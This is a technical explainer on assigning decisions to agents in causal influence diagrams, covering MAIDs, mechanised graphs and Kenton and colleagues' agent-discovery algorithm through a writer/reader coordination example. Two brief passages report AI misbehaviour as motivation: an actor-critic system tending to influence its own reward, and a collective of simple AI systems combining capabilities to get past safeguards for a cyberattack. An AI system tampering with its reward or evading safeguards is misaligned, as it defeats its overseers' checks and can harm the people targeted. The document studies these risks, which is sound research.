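# One agent or several: assigning decisions to agents in causal graphs of multi-component systems

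## What does it mean for a decision in a causal graph to belong to an agent?

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes stand for a system's variables and whose arrows stand for direct causal influences. Researchers who study decision-making also mark some variables as decisions and others as goals. When a system has several decision-makers, they record which decisions belong to whom. This is easy for two firms or two chess players, but harder when the parts of a system make choices that feed into one result, as with a language model and the tools it calls, or a person working with a model. Those decisions could belong to one agent or several, and the physical boundaries between the parts do not determine which.

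A small example has the same difficulty. A data-processing job has two components: the writer, which saves a file, and the reader, which opens it. Each picks one of two file formats, 0 or 1, with no information about the other's pick. The job pays 1 if both pick format 0, 2 if both pick format 1, and nothing if the picks differ. One engineer might describe the pair as a single agent with two settings to choose. Another might describe it as two agents who want the same thing and have to coordinate. The wiring and the payoffs are the same under both descriptions, so is the pair one agent or two? (The example and the calculations on it are the author's own.)

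### Causal graphs, decisions and utilities

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal graphs in which each variable has an equation that sets its value from other variables and random noise. An arrow runs from W to V when V's equation depends on W. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations. A hard intervention, written do(Y = y), fixes a variable at a constant. A soft intervention substitutes a different equation, which may still depend on other variables. Because the arrows are causal, an intervention can affect only variables downstream of it. Forcing the writer's output to format 1 can change whether the job succeeds, but it cannot change the reader's pick, since no arrow leads from the writer's output to the reader's pick.

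Influence diagrams add types of node to causal graphs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines them for a single agent. Chance variables describe the environment, decision variables are what the agent chooses, and utility variables are what the agent values. By convention, circles stand for chance nodes, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into a decision node shows what information the agent has when it chooses, but doesn't specify how the choice depends on that information.

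A decision rule fills that gap. It is a function that takes what the agent observes at a decision and returns a choice, or probabilities over the possible choices. The writer and the reader observe nothing, so each decision rule is a single number, the probability of picking format 1.

A diagram with decision nodes is an incomplete model until each decision has a decision rule. With those rules, the decision nodes behave like chance nodes, and the graph defines a probability for every combination of values. The expected utility is then the sum of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If the writer picks format 1 with probability a and the reader picks it with probability b, the expected payoff of the job is 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

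### Multi-agent influence diagrams

The standard diagram for several decision-makers is the multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, which Koller and Milch (2001) introduced in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. A MAID consists of

- a set of agents;
- an acyclic graph of chance, decision and utility nodes, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its start;
- a division of the decisions and utilities among the agents, so that agent i has its own decisions Dⁱ and its own utilities Uⁱ;
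- a probability distribution for each chance node given its parents (the nodes with arrows into it), and a payoff function for each utility node.

In Koller and Milch's example, Alice is considering building a patio, which would be worth more to her with a view of the ocean, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing. The decisions about the poison and the patio belong to Alice, and the decision about the doctor belongs to Bob.

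How decisions are divided among agents matters when defining rational behaviour. An agent's strategy consists of the decision rules for all its decisions, and its expected utility is the expected sum of its utility nodes. A best response is a strategy that maximises an agent's expected utility given the other agents' decision rules. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

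Under these definitions, saying that a decision in a MAID belongs to an agent specifies only which utilities count when the agent compares decision rules and which decision rules can change together. The definitions do not mention bodies, processes or company boundaries.

The writer and reader example shows both effects. Suppose they are two agents, each valuing the job's payoff. If the reader picks format 1 with probability b, the writer expects 1 − b from format 0 and 2b from format 1, which are equal when b is 1/3. The game therefore has three Nash equilibria: both pick 0, both pick 1, or each picks 1 with probability 1/3. The last yields an expected payoff of only 2/3. The two agents can stay at format 0 indefinitely, because either one switching alone would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. If one agent owns both decisions, it can change both rules at once, and its only optimal choice is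 format 1 for both.

In the two-agent version, a shared payoff needs two utility nodes with the same parents and values, because every utility node in a MAID has an owner. Koller and Milch draw such a pair as one diamond in two colours. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid the duplication by treating utilities as functions of the variables and leaving them out of the graph. They do this because they consider the connection between two utility nodes computed from the same quantity to be logical, not causal. For example, if one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, there is no physical link between their utilities that anyone could tamper with to change how the first agent values bicycles.

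The modeller supplies the division of decisions among agents as an input. Koller and Milch begin their formal definition with a set of agents and assign each one its decision variables. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) and *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) do the same. The modeller can colour the writer and the reader as one agent or as two, and both diagrams are legitimate MAIDs. This hardly matters for a game between Alice and Bob, because everybody agrees on who they are. For machine-learning systems, Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often just assume the causal model with little justification, and that errors in it carry over into the safety analysis. DeepMind (2022), announcing their work, asked how anyone knows that such a diagram is an accurate model of a training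 setup.

### Mechanism nodes and two kinds of change

An ordinary MAID doesn't show why an agent uses one decision rule rather than another. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds this information by giving every variable an extra parent, its mechanism node, which represents how the variable depends on its other parents. For a decision, the mechanism node is the decision rule. For a chance or utility node, it holds the parameters of the probability distribution. Arrows between mechanism nodes show what each decision rule responds to. The resulting graph is called a mechanised causal graph.

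Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ordinary graph is a chain from choice to position to utility. The mechanised graph adds nodes for the slipperiness of the ice, the placement of the cheese and the mouse's decision rule, and the first two have arrows into the third. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had the chance to learn this, it would go left.

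The proviso about learning separates two kinds of intervention. Suppose that after many trials the mouse has learned to go right, which gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter then changes the odds for a single trial, so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, the mouse still goes right and its chance of success falls to 30%. If the experimenter changes the odds for every trial, the mouse learns to go left and again succeeds 70% of the time. (These percentages are calculated here from the published probabilities.) Hammond and colleagues call a change *pre-policy* if agents know about it before they choose their decision rules, and *post-policy* if it comes after they have chosen. In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy change is an intervention on a mechanism node, and a post-policy change is an intervention on an ordinary variable. The distinction does not depend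 on the order of moves within the game.

With several agents, a pre-policy change to one decision can alter another agent's behaviour even if the ordinary graph has no arrow between the two decisions. For example, suppose the writer and the reader are separate agents who have settled on format 0, and an engineer forces the writer to use format 1. If the change comes after the rules are set, the reader stays with format 0 and the utility is 0. If the reader's rule can adapt to the change, its best response is format 1, and the utility is 2.

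Hammond and colleagues use a job market as an example. A worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to attend university. Attendance costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2, and a job is worth 5. The firm's hiring system uses only the worker's education to decide. If somebody forces the worker to attend and the hiring rule does not adapt, the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the worker and firm were in. If an announced lottery assigns university places instead, the firm has time to adapt. Education then carries no information about temperament, so the firm's best rule is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

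Unlike the ordinary graph, the graph of mechanism nodes may contain cycles. The writer's best rule depends on the reader's and the reader's on the writer's, so arrows run both ways between them. The Nash equilibria are the pairs of rules in which each is a best response to the other. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a similar game, the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to attend the same event but one prefers the opera and the other the football. This game also has three equilibria. In their mechanised graph, no arrow runs from the second player's payoffs to the first player's decision rule, because the first player has no reason to respond to a change in those payoffs if the second player's rule stays the same.

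An experimenter could look for that missing arrow as evidence of which agent a decision belongs to. A decision rule responds directly to its owner's payoffs, but to other agents' payoffs only through what those agents then do. Kenton and colleagues base their method of discovering agents on arrows that represent this direct response, which they call terminal edges. They assign all the decisions and utilities linked by such edges to one agent. The writer and the reader are a difficult case for any test of this kind because the same payoff affects both of their decision rules.

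### From influence diagrams to collective agents

The question of which agent a decision belongs to came late to this literature. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when a single compact diagram replaced unwieldy decision trees. These diagrams had one decision-maker, so every decision belonged to that person. Koller and Milch (2003) extended them to games as multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), mainly to save computation. In one of their examples, n landowners build along a new road, each seeing only what stands immediately to the north. The MAID grows in proportion to n, while the equivalent game tree grows exponentially. For that purpose, it was reasonable to take the list of players as given.

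Hammond and colleagues then made the diagrams causal. The arrows between chance variables in a MAID need only encode statistical dependence, which is enough for finding equilibria but not for predicting the effect of an intervention. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows are causal whatever decision rules the agents adopt. Kenton and colleagues, working from a version of that framework still forthcoming in 2022, were the first in this line of work to treat the labels as something to discover by experiment. They characterise agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Jørgensen and colleagues start from a game with several agents already in it and ask when a simpler model that replaces a group with a single agent still predicts the group's behaviour correctly.

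### What depends on the count

Researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system has reason to influence. Under a common criterion for a single agent, these are the variables on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. The health of Bob's tree lies on the path from Alice's poison to her view, so she has a reason to damage it. Bob has a reason to protect it, assuming he wants to keep it. If a couple owned both plots and made all three decisions for their joint benefit, poisoning the tree would make sense only if the view were worth more to them than the tree. The causal arrows could be identical in the two cases, but a modeller who got the number of agents wrong would draw the wrong conclusion about who wants the tree dead.

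The same mistake is easier to make with software. Kenton and colleagues describe a seemingly reasonable diagram that treats an actor-critic, a common type of reinforcement-learning system, as a single agent. The diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence its own reward, although in practice it tries to.

Jørgensen and colleagues consider groups that nobody designed as agents. Several simple AI systems might together form a collective agent whose goals and capabilities differ from those of every member. They mention that agents with individually harmless capabilities might combine them to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. An auditor who checked each component separately against its own objective could pass all of them and miss the collective agent.

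## How does the discovery method find decisions and group them into agents?

Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of agents as systems that act for reasons. They build their method on the idea that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. On this view, a firm that sets the price it expects to bring in the most profit is an agent. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew about it, it would probably charge something else. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

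To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change what a system's actions lead to, give the system the chance to respond, and see whether its decision rule changes. Watching its behaviour is not enough. Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed that a system is an agent if an objective gives a much shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock could pass this test, since its size is optimal for blocking the water. They add that the test fails for very simple choices, such as the writer's and the reader's, because the description of a policy with one yes-or-no choice is already too short to compress.

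Algorithm 1 turns the results of such experiments into a mechanised causal graph and marks some of the edges between mechanism nodes as terminal. Algorithm 2 turns that graph into a game graph, in which colours show which decisions and utilities belong to which agent. Kenton and colleagues thus infer the owners from the mechanisms that each decision rule responds to, whereas Hammond and colleagues take the owners as given and derive those responses from the graph.

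### What the experimenter needs

The experimenter starts with a list of variables, a mechanism node for each, and a way to measure and set all of them. Setting a mechanism is a pre-policy change, so anything able to adapt to it can do so. To measure a decision rule, the experimenter observes many trials after any learning has settled. An exact measurement would take infinitely many trials.

Kenton and colleagues show how to get mechanism nodes from ordinary repeated trials, using a bandit algorithm, a simple learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in round 2 depends on its round-1 pick and the reward that followed, so the way rewards depend on picks influences the round-2 policy through what happened in round 1. The modeller sums out the round-1 pick and reward, which turns that influence into a direct edge from the reward mechanism to the policy.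 The modeller then merges the mechanism nodes of the two rounds, leaving a mechanised graph with two ordinary variables, the pick and the reward.

Ryan Carey, a co-author of Hammond's paper on causal games, questioned this requirement in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the method. He wrote that a physical system does not come with its variables sorted into ordinary ones and mechanisms. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, agreed that the formalism relies on the division and pointed to the bandit derivation as a natural way to obtain it.

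*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a similar objection with a version of the mouse example. A modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper also criticises the method for requiring utilities to be among the measured variables, and calls the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. Everitt would partly agree, since he wrote that the main value of the work is to clarify concepts and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist.

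### Finding the edges

Algorithm 1 begins with leave-one-out causal discovery. To find out whether an edge runs from W to V, the experimenter holds every variable except W and V fixed, changes W, and checks whether the distribution of V changes. If it changes for at least one setting of the other variables, W influences V directly, because any indirect route would pass through a fixed variable. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables. Kenton and colleagues prove in one line that the procedure finds the right graph, since an edge in a causal graph means this kind of response. The procedure also works when edges form a cycle, as those between decision rules often do.

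In reply to a question, Kenton estimated that the method's running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But to establish that a pair has no edge, the procedure must also check every setting of the other variables. With N yes-or-no variables, each pair has 2^(N − 2) such settings (the author's own count). Faster algorithms exist for systems that satisfy extra assumptions.

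The algorithm then sorts the edges into those between ordinary variables, those between mechanism nodes, and those from a mechanism node to the variable it governs. If an edge runs from an ordinary variable to a mechanism node, or if a variable does not have exactly one mechanism, the algorithm reports that the graph is not a mechanised causal graph and stops.

### Terminal edges

An edge between two mechanism nodes shows that a decision rule responds to something, but not why. The mouse on the ice adapts both to how slippery the floor is and to where the cheese usually lies, yet it wants only the cheese for its own sake. To separate the two, the experimenter has to be able to cut a variable off from its causes. Kenton and colleagues call the tool for this a structural mechanism intervention. It sets the mechanism of V to some value m under which V no longer depends on its parents:

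Pr(V | parents of V, do(mechanism of V = m)) = Pr(V | do(mechanism of V = m)).

V may still be random, but it does not depend on the values of its parents. The experimenter makes the cut in the mechanism so that an agent can learn about the cut and adjust.

An edge from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests. (The names given to them here are the author's own.)

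In the *own-sake test*, the experimenter stops every child of W (every variable that W directly affects) from depending on its parents. The edge passes if the mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W under some version of this intervention. If the response disappears, W mattered only because of its effects on other variables.

In the *purpose test*, the experimenter makes every child of V independent of its parents, so that V affects nothing. The edge passes if V's mechanism then stops responding to W's mechanism, however the experimenter makes the children independent. If V's mechanism still responds when V affects nothing, it is not adapting to bring about a result.

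A content recommender shows why the purpose test is necessary. In an example that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the recommender's utility is the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts. If engineers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change how the predicted clicks are calculated. An edge therefore runs from the mechanism for people's reactions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. Neither variable has any children in the graph, so the edge passes the own-sake test. It fails the purpose test, because the response continues although predicted clicks affect nothing further. Without that test, the method would label predicted clicks as a decision. (Kenton and colleagues draw the edge; the author has applied the tests to it.)

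### The mouse

Let p be the probability that the mouse lands on the side it chose, 0.75 in the original set-up, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right, 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If it chooses left, the probability is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The advantage of choosing right is the difference between these, which simplifies to

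(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Right is therefore better when p and q are both above or both below one half, and left is better when one is above and the other below. Kenton and colleagues state this rule, but the formula and the figures in the table were derived for this report.

| p (lands on the chosen side) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
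|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

If the ice gets slightly slipperier, so that the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.6, the mouse still chooses right, which remains its best option. An experimenter who tried only this change would conclude that the mouse ignores the ice. The mouse switches to left if p falls below one half, because it then usually lands on the side it did not choose. It also switches to left if only the cheese moves to the left. If both changes happen together, it chooses right again.

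Leave-one-out discovery thus finds both edges into the mouse's decision rule, one from the position mechanism, which contains p, and one from the utility mechanism, which contains q. It finds no edge between those two mechanisms because neither the ice nor the cheese responds to the other.

The edge from the utility mechanism is terminal because the utility has no children, so the own-sake test has nothing to cut and the response remains. For the purpose test, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, for example by putting it on the right-hand square in every trial. The location of the cheese still affects how often the mouse eats, but the mouse's choice no longer does, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule when q changes.

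The edge from the position mechanism is not terminal, because the mouse responds to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The only child of position is the utility, and the experimenter can cut that link by giving the mouse cheese at the same rate wherever it ends up. Left and right are then equally good for every value of p, so the mouse stops adapting to the ice.

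### Labels and colours

Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. For each terminal edge from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, it labels V a decision and W a utility. All remaining variables are chance nodes. It then picks an uncoloured decision or utility and gives a new colour to that node and every node connected to it by a chain of terminal edges, whichever way the edges point. It repeats this until every decision and utility has a colour. Under this grouping rule, each colour stands for one agent.

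In the mouse example, the method uses the one terminal edge to label the left-or-right choice a decision and the cheese a utility, and gives both the same colour. It labels the position a chance node. In a system where X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other, there are no terminal edges and so no agents, and the method outputs an ordinary causal graph.

The method gives the actor and the critic different colours in an actor-critic system. In the simple version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the critic predicts a reward for each possible action and the actor picks an action. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its prediction is accurate. One terminal edge runs from the mechanism of Y to the actor's decision rule, and another runs from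 the mechanism of the critic's utility to the critic's decision rule. No terminal edge links the two pairs. With the critic's rule fixed, the actor does not respond to a change in how actions affect the world, because its utility does not include the actual reward.

In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a learning system makes two choices in succession, and a human can override either of them. Both choices affect the same utility, so terminal edges run from that utility's mechanism to both decision rules. The grouping rule therefore assigns both choices to one agent and gives them the same colour. They want this result because the example is about a single system acting at two times.

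### The writer and the reader

The graph of the writer and the reader has almost the same shape. (All of this analysis is the author's own.) The ordinary variables are the writer's pick, the reader's pick and the payoff, and each pick has an edge to the payoff. The mechanism nodes are the two decision rules and the payoff table, which sets what each pair of picks earns.

To test whether the writer responds to the payoff table, the experimenter fixes the reader's rule at format 0. The writer's best response is format 0, which earns 1 instead of nothing. The experimenter then changes the table so that it gives 1 when the picks differ and nothing when they match. The writer's best response is now format 1, so an edge runs from the payoff table to the writer's decision rule. As with the ice, not every change reveals the edge. If the experimenter instead swaps the two rewards in the original table,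 so that matching on format 0 gives 2 and matching on format 1 gives 1, the writer still picks format 0.

The payoff has no children, so the edge passes the own-sake test. For the purpose test, the experimenter has to make the payoff independent of both picks and compare tables such as "always pay 1" and "always pay 2". The writer can't affect the payoff under either table, so it has no reason to change its rule, and the edge is terminal. The same experiments with the roles reversed give a terminal edge from the payoff table to the reader's rule.

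The edges that run both ways between the two decision rules are not terminal, because the writer and the reader stop responding to each other's rules if the payoff ignores the picks. Their responses to each other therefore don't affect the colouring. The terminal edges from the shared payoff connect all three variables, so the grouping rule gives them one colour and the method returns one agent.

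The discovery method would return the same answer whether one controller set both formats or two separate components did. When the experimenter tests the writer's rule, the reader's rule is fixed, so even a controller that owned both decisions could change only the writer's. Hammond and colleagues similarly define a best response for a single decision as one that maximises the owner's expected utility with every other decision rule fixed, including the owner's rules for other decisions. The payoff is the same with one owner or two, so the best responses are the same. An experiment that left both rules free might reveal a difference, because two agents could settle on format 0 and a single owner would not, but the tests that mark terminal edges do not include one.

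### The five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct game graph if five assumptions hold. The assumption about the number of agents uses a simplified graph that contains only decisions and utilities. In this *decision-utility graph*, an arrow runs from a decision to a utility of the same agent if the decision affects that utility along some path that does not pass through another of the agent's utilities. In plain words, the assumptions are:

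1. Each connected piece of the decision-utility graph contains all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent makes the choice that maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face.
3. If several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same fixed order.
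4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way, or set it to any constant if it has no parents.

Assumption 2 implies that agents find out about the experimenter's changes and can work out how to respond. Assumption 3 prevents false positives. When the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, left and right are equally good, so the mouse could switch sides for no reason. If it did so just as the cheese moved, it would seem to be responding to the cheese. Assumption 5 is hard to satisfy in a real system, because the experimenter must be able to rewire any part of it and let the other parts adapt.

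Finding decisions requires weaker conditions than these. The method will identify a decision if the graph includes a utility that the decision affects, or a variable on the path to that utility, and if the included variable matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change a mechanism in a way that alters the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change. However, under these weaker conditions, the method may also find decisions that do not exist.

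Some assumption about rationality is unavoidable, because behaviour alone does not determine a system's utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable is a perfectly rational agent if its utility is constant, since all its actions are then equally good. The rock in the pipe is an agent in this sense. They relate the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, although many reward functions usually fit. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition for the same reason it fails Kenton and colleagues' definition.

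If all five assumptions hold, Theorem 1 guarantees that running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 returns the true game graph, with the right edges, labels and colours. The preprint describes the result as an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data. The published abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), more cautiously describes discovering "the presence of agents" for a given set of variables and under certain assumptions. Whether a system contains any agent is an easier question than how many it contains. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, Kenton said he had no results on this, though he expected a coarser choice of variables to preserve the presence of agency but not the exact number of agents.

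### Where the number of agents comes from

The proof of Theorem 1 deals with the causal edges, the decisions, the utilities and the colours, in that order, and relies on experiments for most of the steps.

When a utility lies downstream of a decision by the same agent, Assumption 5 lets the experimenter make every variable on the path between them copy the one before, so that the utility is 1 for one choice and 0 for the other. The experimenter can also make all other variables independent of the decision. The agent makes the choice that yields 1. If the experimenter inverts the utility's mechanism, the agent switches, which reveals an edge from that mechanism to the decision rule. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its children, all rules are equally good, and by Assumption 3 the agent does not switch. The edge passes both tests, and Algorithm 2 labels both nodes correctly.

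The proof also has to show that nothing else gets these labels. Assumption 4 directly excludes terminal edges into anything that is not a decision. For utilities, suppose the experimenter cuts off a non-utility variable from its children and holds all other mechanisms fixed except one agent's decision rule. Nothing about that variable can then affect the agent's expected utility, so the agent does not respond to it. Every terminal edge therefore links a decision to a utility of the same agent. Apart from their direction, the terminal edges are the arrows of the decision-utility graph.

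In the last step, Algorithm 2 gives each connected set of terminal edges its own colour. These sets match the connected pieces of the decision-utility graph. By Assumption 1, each piece belongs to exactly one agent, so there are as many colours as agents. Experiments establish which decisions respond to which utilities, but this last step uses only Assumption 1 to infer that connected decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. If the assumption is false for some system, the tests in Algorithm 1 will not detect this, and the method will still return a number of agents.

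Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this. If one agent's decisions fell into two unconnected pieces, the agent could reason about each piece without considering the other, and there would be "no way to experimentally distinguish" it from two separate agents. They therefore assume for simplicity that only separate agents reason about their decisions independently. For example, if one controller ran two unrelated data-processing jobs, each with its own payoff, the method would find two agents. Two controllers with one job each would produce the same experimental results. The difference doesn't affect behaviour, so counting two agents does little harm.

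This reason supports only part of the assumption, however. Assumption 1 rules out one agent whose decisions lie in two pieces, but it also rules out two agents whose decisions lie in the same piece. This distinction between the two halves of the assumption is this report's own. If the writer and the reader are separate agents, they are in the second situation, and the number of agents matters because two agents can get stuck on format 0, while a single owner cannot. Their decisions are not independent, so the argument about independent decisions does not apply to them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that agents with a shared utility violate the assumption.

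The same dependence appears in the reverse translation. Algorithm 3 constructs the mechanised graph from a game graph. It adds an edge into a decision rule from each mechanism that matters for choosing that rule well (strategic relevance), and marks the edge as terminal if it comes from one of the owner's utilities in the decision-utility graph. By Theorem 2, applying Algorithm 3 to a game graph and then Algorithm 2 to the result recovers the original game graph. The proof again relies on Assumption 1 for the colours, since under that assumption colour depends only on which nodes are connected.

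If an engineer draws the writer and the reader as two agents with one shared payoff node, Algorithm 3 produces terminal edges from the payoff table to both decision rules. Algorithm 2 then gives both decisions and the payoff node the same colour, which marks them as one agent. The resulting graph has the same decisions, utility and causal edges as the engineer's, but one agent instead of two.

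## What changes in a game when two decisions have one owner instead of two?

An agent chooses the rules for all its decisions together, so assigning two decisions to one agent instead of two changes which alternatives that agent can compare. Write u(a, b) for the job's expected payoff, 2ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are again the probabilities that the writer and the reader pick format 1. If one agent owns both decisions, it settles on (a, b) only if

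u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b′) for every a′ and b′.

If two agents own one decision each and value the same payoff, (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium if

u(a, b) ≥ u(a′, b) for every a′, and u(a, b) ≥ u(a, b′) for every b′.

The two-owner conditions check only alternatives that differ from (a, b) in one rule. Any pair of rules that is best for a single owner is therefore also an equilibrium for two owners, but two owners may have further equilibria that pay less. (The calculations on the writer and the reader in this section are the author's own.)

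### Neither component sees the other's pick

With two owners, the game has the same three equilibria as before, worth 2, 1 and 2/3. A single owner would accept only the one worth 2. The table compares the three equilibria with two pairs of rules that are not equilibria.

| Writer's a | Reader's b | Expected payoff | Can either component improve it alone? | Can an owner of both improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
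| 1 | 1 | 2 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | no | yes |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

A single owner can improve on the pair (1/3, 1/3) with a small step, because raising both probabilities slightly increases the payoff, although raising either one alone has no effect. Improving on format 0 takes a large step. If the owner raises both probabilities from 0 to t, the payoff becomes 1 − 2t + 3t², which does not exceed 1 until t passes 2/3. A single learner that improves both rules in small steps could therefore stay at format 0, just as two agents could. Finding the pair stuck at format 0 is evidence of two owners only if a single owner would have compared rules that far apart.

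### The reader sees the writer's pick

Now suppose the reader sees which format the writer used before picking its own. The reader's decision rule then consists of two numbers: b₀, the probability of picking format 1 after seeing format 0, and b₁, the probability of picking it after seeing format 1. The expected payoff is 2ab₁ + (1 − a)(1 − b₀).

A single owner sets a and b₁ to 1 and gets 2. Two owners can do the same, and they no longer have an equilibrium worth 2/3, because if the writer used each format some of the time, the reader would match whatever it saw, and the writer would then prefer format 1. But an equilibrium worth 1 remains, in which the writer picks format 0 and the reader picks format 0 whatever it sees. If the writer switched to format 1, it would get 0 instead of 1. The reader loses nothing by ignoring what it sees, because it never sees format 1.

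Game theorists usually exclude such equilibria by requiring subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of a game that one can solve independently of the rest. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, every agent plays a best response in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and may break something if it moves quickly. The second sees how the first moved and decides whether to patrol and repair any damage. It gets 6 if everything ends up in good repair, and loses 1 if it patrols. In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second would patrol whether the first moved quickly or slowly. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because there is nothing to repair after a slow move, so patrolling would give the second robot 5 instead of 6.

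It excludes the reader's fixed rule for the same reason. If the reader saw format 1, picking format 1 would earn 2 instead of nothing. Once the reader matches whatever it sees, the writer earns 1 by using format 0 and 2 by using format 1. The prediction is now the same with one owner or two: the writer and the reader use format 1, and the reader would pick format 0 if somebody forced the writer to use it.

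When the reader can see the writer's pick, an experimenter cannot tell from the behaviour of rational agents whether the two decisions have one owner or two, whatever payoffs are in the table. The reader makes the best pick for each format it might see, so the writer picks the format that leads to the largest payoff in the table. A single owner would reach the same payoff.

### Strategic relevance

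The two versions of the game differ in which decision rules depend on which others. Koller and Milch call the rule for one decision, D′, *strategically relevant* to the rule for another, D, if changing only the rule for D′ can mean that an optimal rule for D is no longer optimal. The old rule for D must give a suboptimal choice in a situation that has some chance of occurring.

They also devised a graphical test, *s-reachability*, which requires no payoffs or probabilities:

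1. Add a node for the decision rule of D′, with an arrow into D′.
2. Treat D and everything its owner observes at D as known.
3. Look for an open path from the new node to any of the owner's utilities downstream of D. The path may follow arrows in either direction.

A node whose value is known blocks a path if the path's two arrows at that node run in the same direction or both point away from it. If both arrows point into a node, it blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something downstream of it, is known. The test finds every relevant rule, but a rule with an open path may not be relevant in the game at hand. An open path shows only that the rule is relevant for at least some payoffs and probabilities.

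When neither the writer nor the reader sees the other's pick, each one's rule is relevant to the other's. To test whether the reader's rule is relevant to the writer's, we treat the writer's pick as known. An unblocked path runs from the reader's rule through the reader's pick to the payoff. The same argument works with the roles reversed, so the arrows between the two rules form a cycle.

If the reader can see the writer's pick, testing the reader's rule means treating both picks as known. Every path from the writer's rule passes through the writer's pick, and knowing that pick blocks the path. Once the reader knows the format, it doesn't matter how likely the writer was to choose it. The writer still has to predict how the reader will respond, so one arrow remains, from the reader's rule to the writer's. Because the arrows form no cycle, one can work out the reader's rule first and then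 the writer's.

Even when one agent sees the other's choice, each agent's best rule can still depend on the other's. In the job market example, the firm sees whether the worker went to university, but it also cares about the worker's temperament, which it cannot see. Arrows from the worker's rule and from temperament meet at education. Because the firm knows the worker's education, a path opens from the worker's rule through education and temperament to the firm's payoff.

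A variant of the writer and reader example has the same structure. Suppose only one of the two formats works each day, each with probability 1/2, and only the writer knows which. The reader sees the writer's pick, and the job is worth 1 if the reader picks the working format and 0 otherwise, whatever the writer picked. A single owner gets 1 by having the writer pick the working format and the reader copy it. Two owners can do this too, but they also have an equilibrium worth 1/2, in which the writer's pick carries no information and the reader ignores it. Subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium, because the best choice at each decision depends on how the other is made, so no smaller part of the game can be solved separately.

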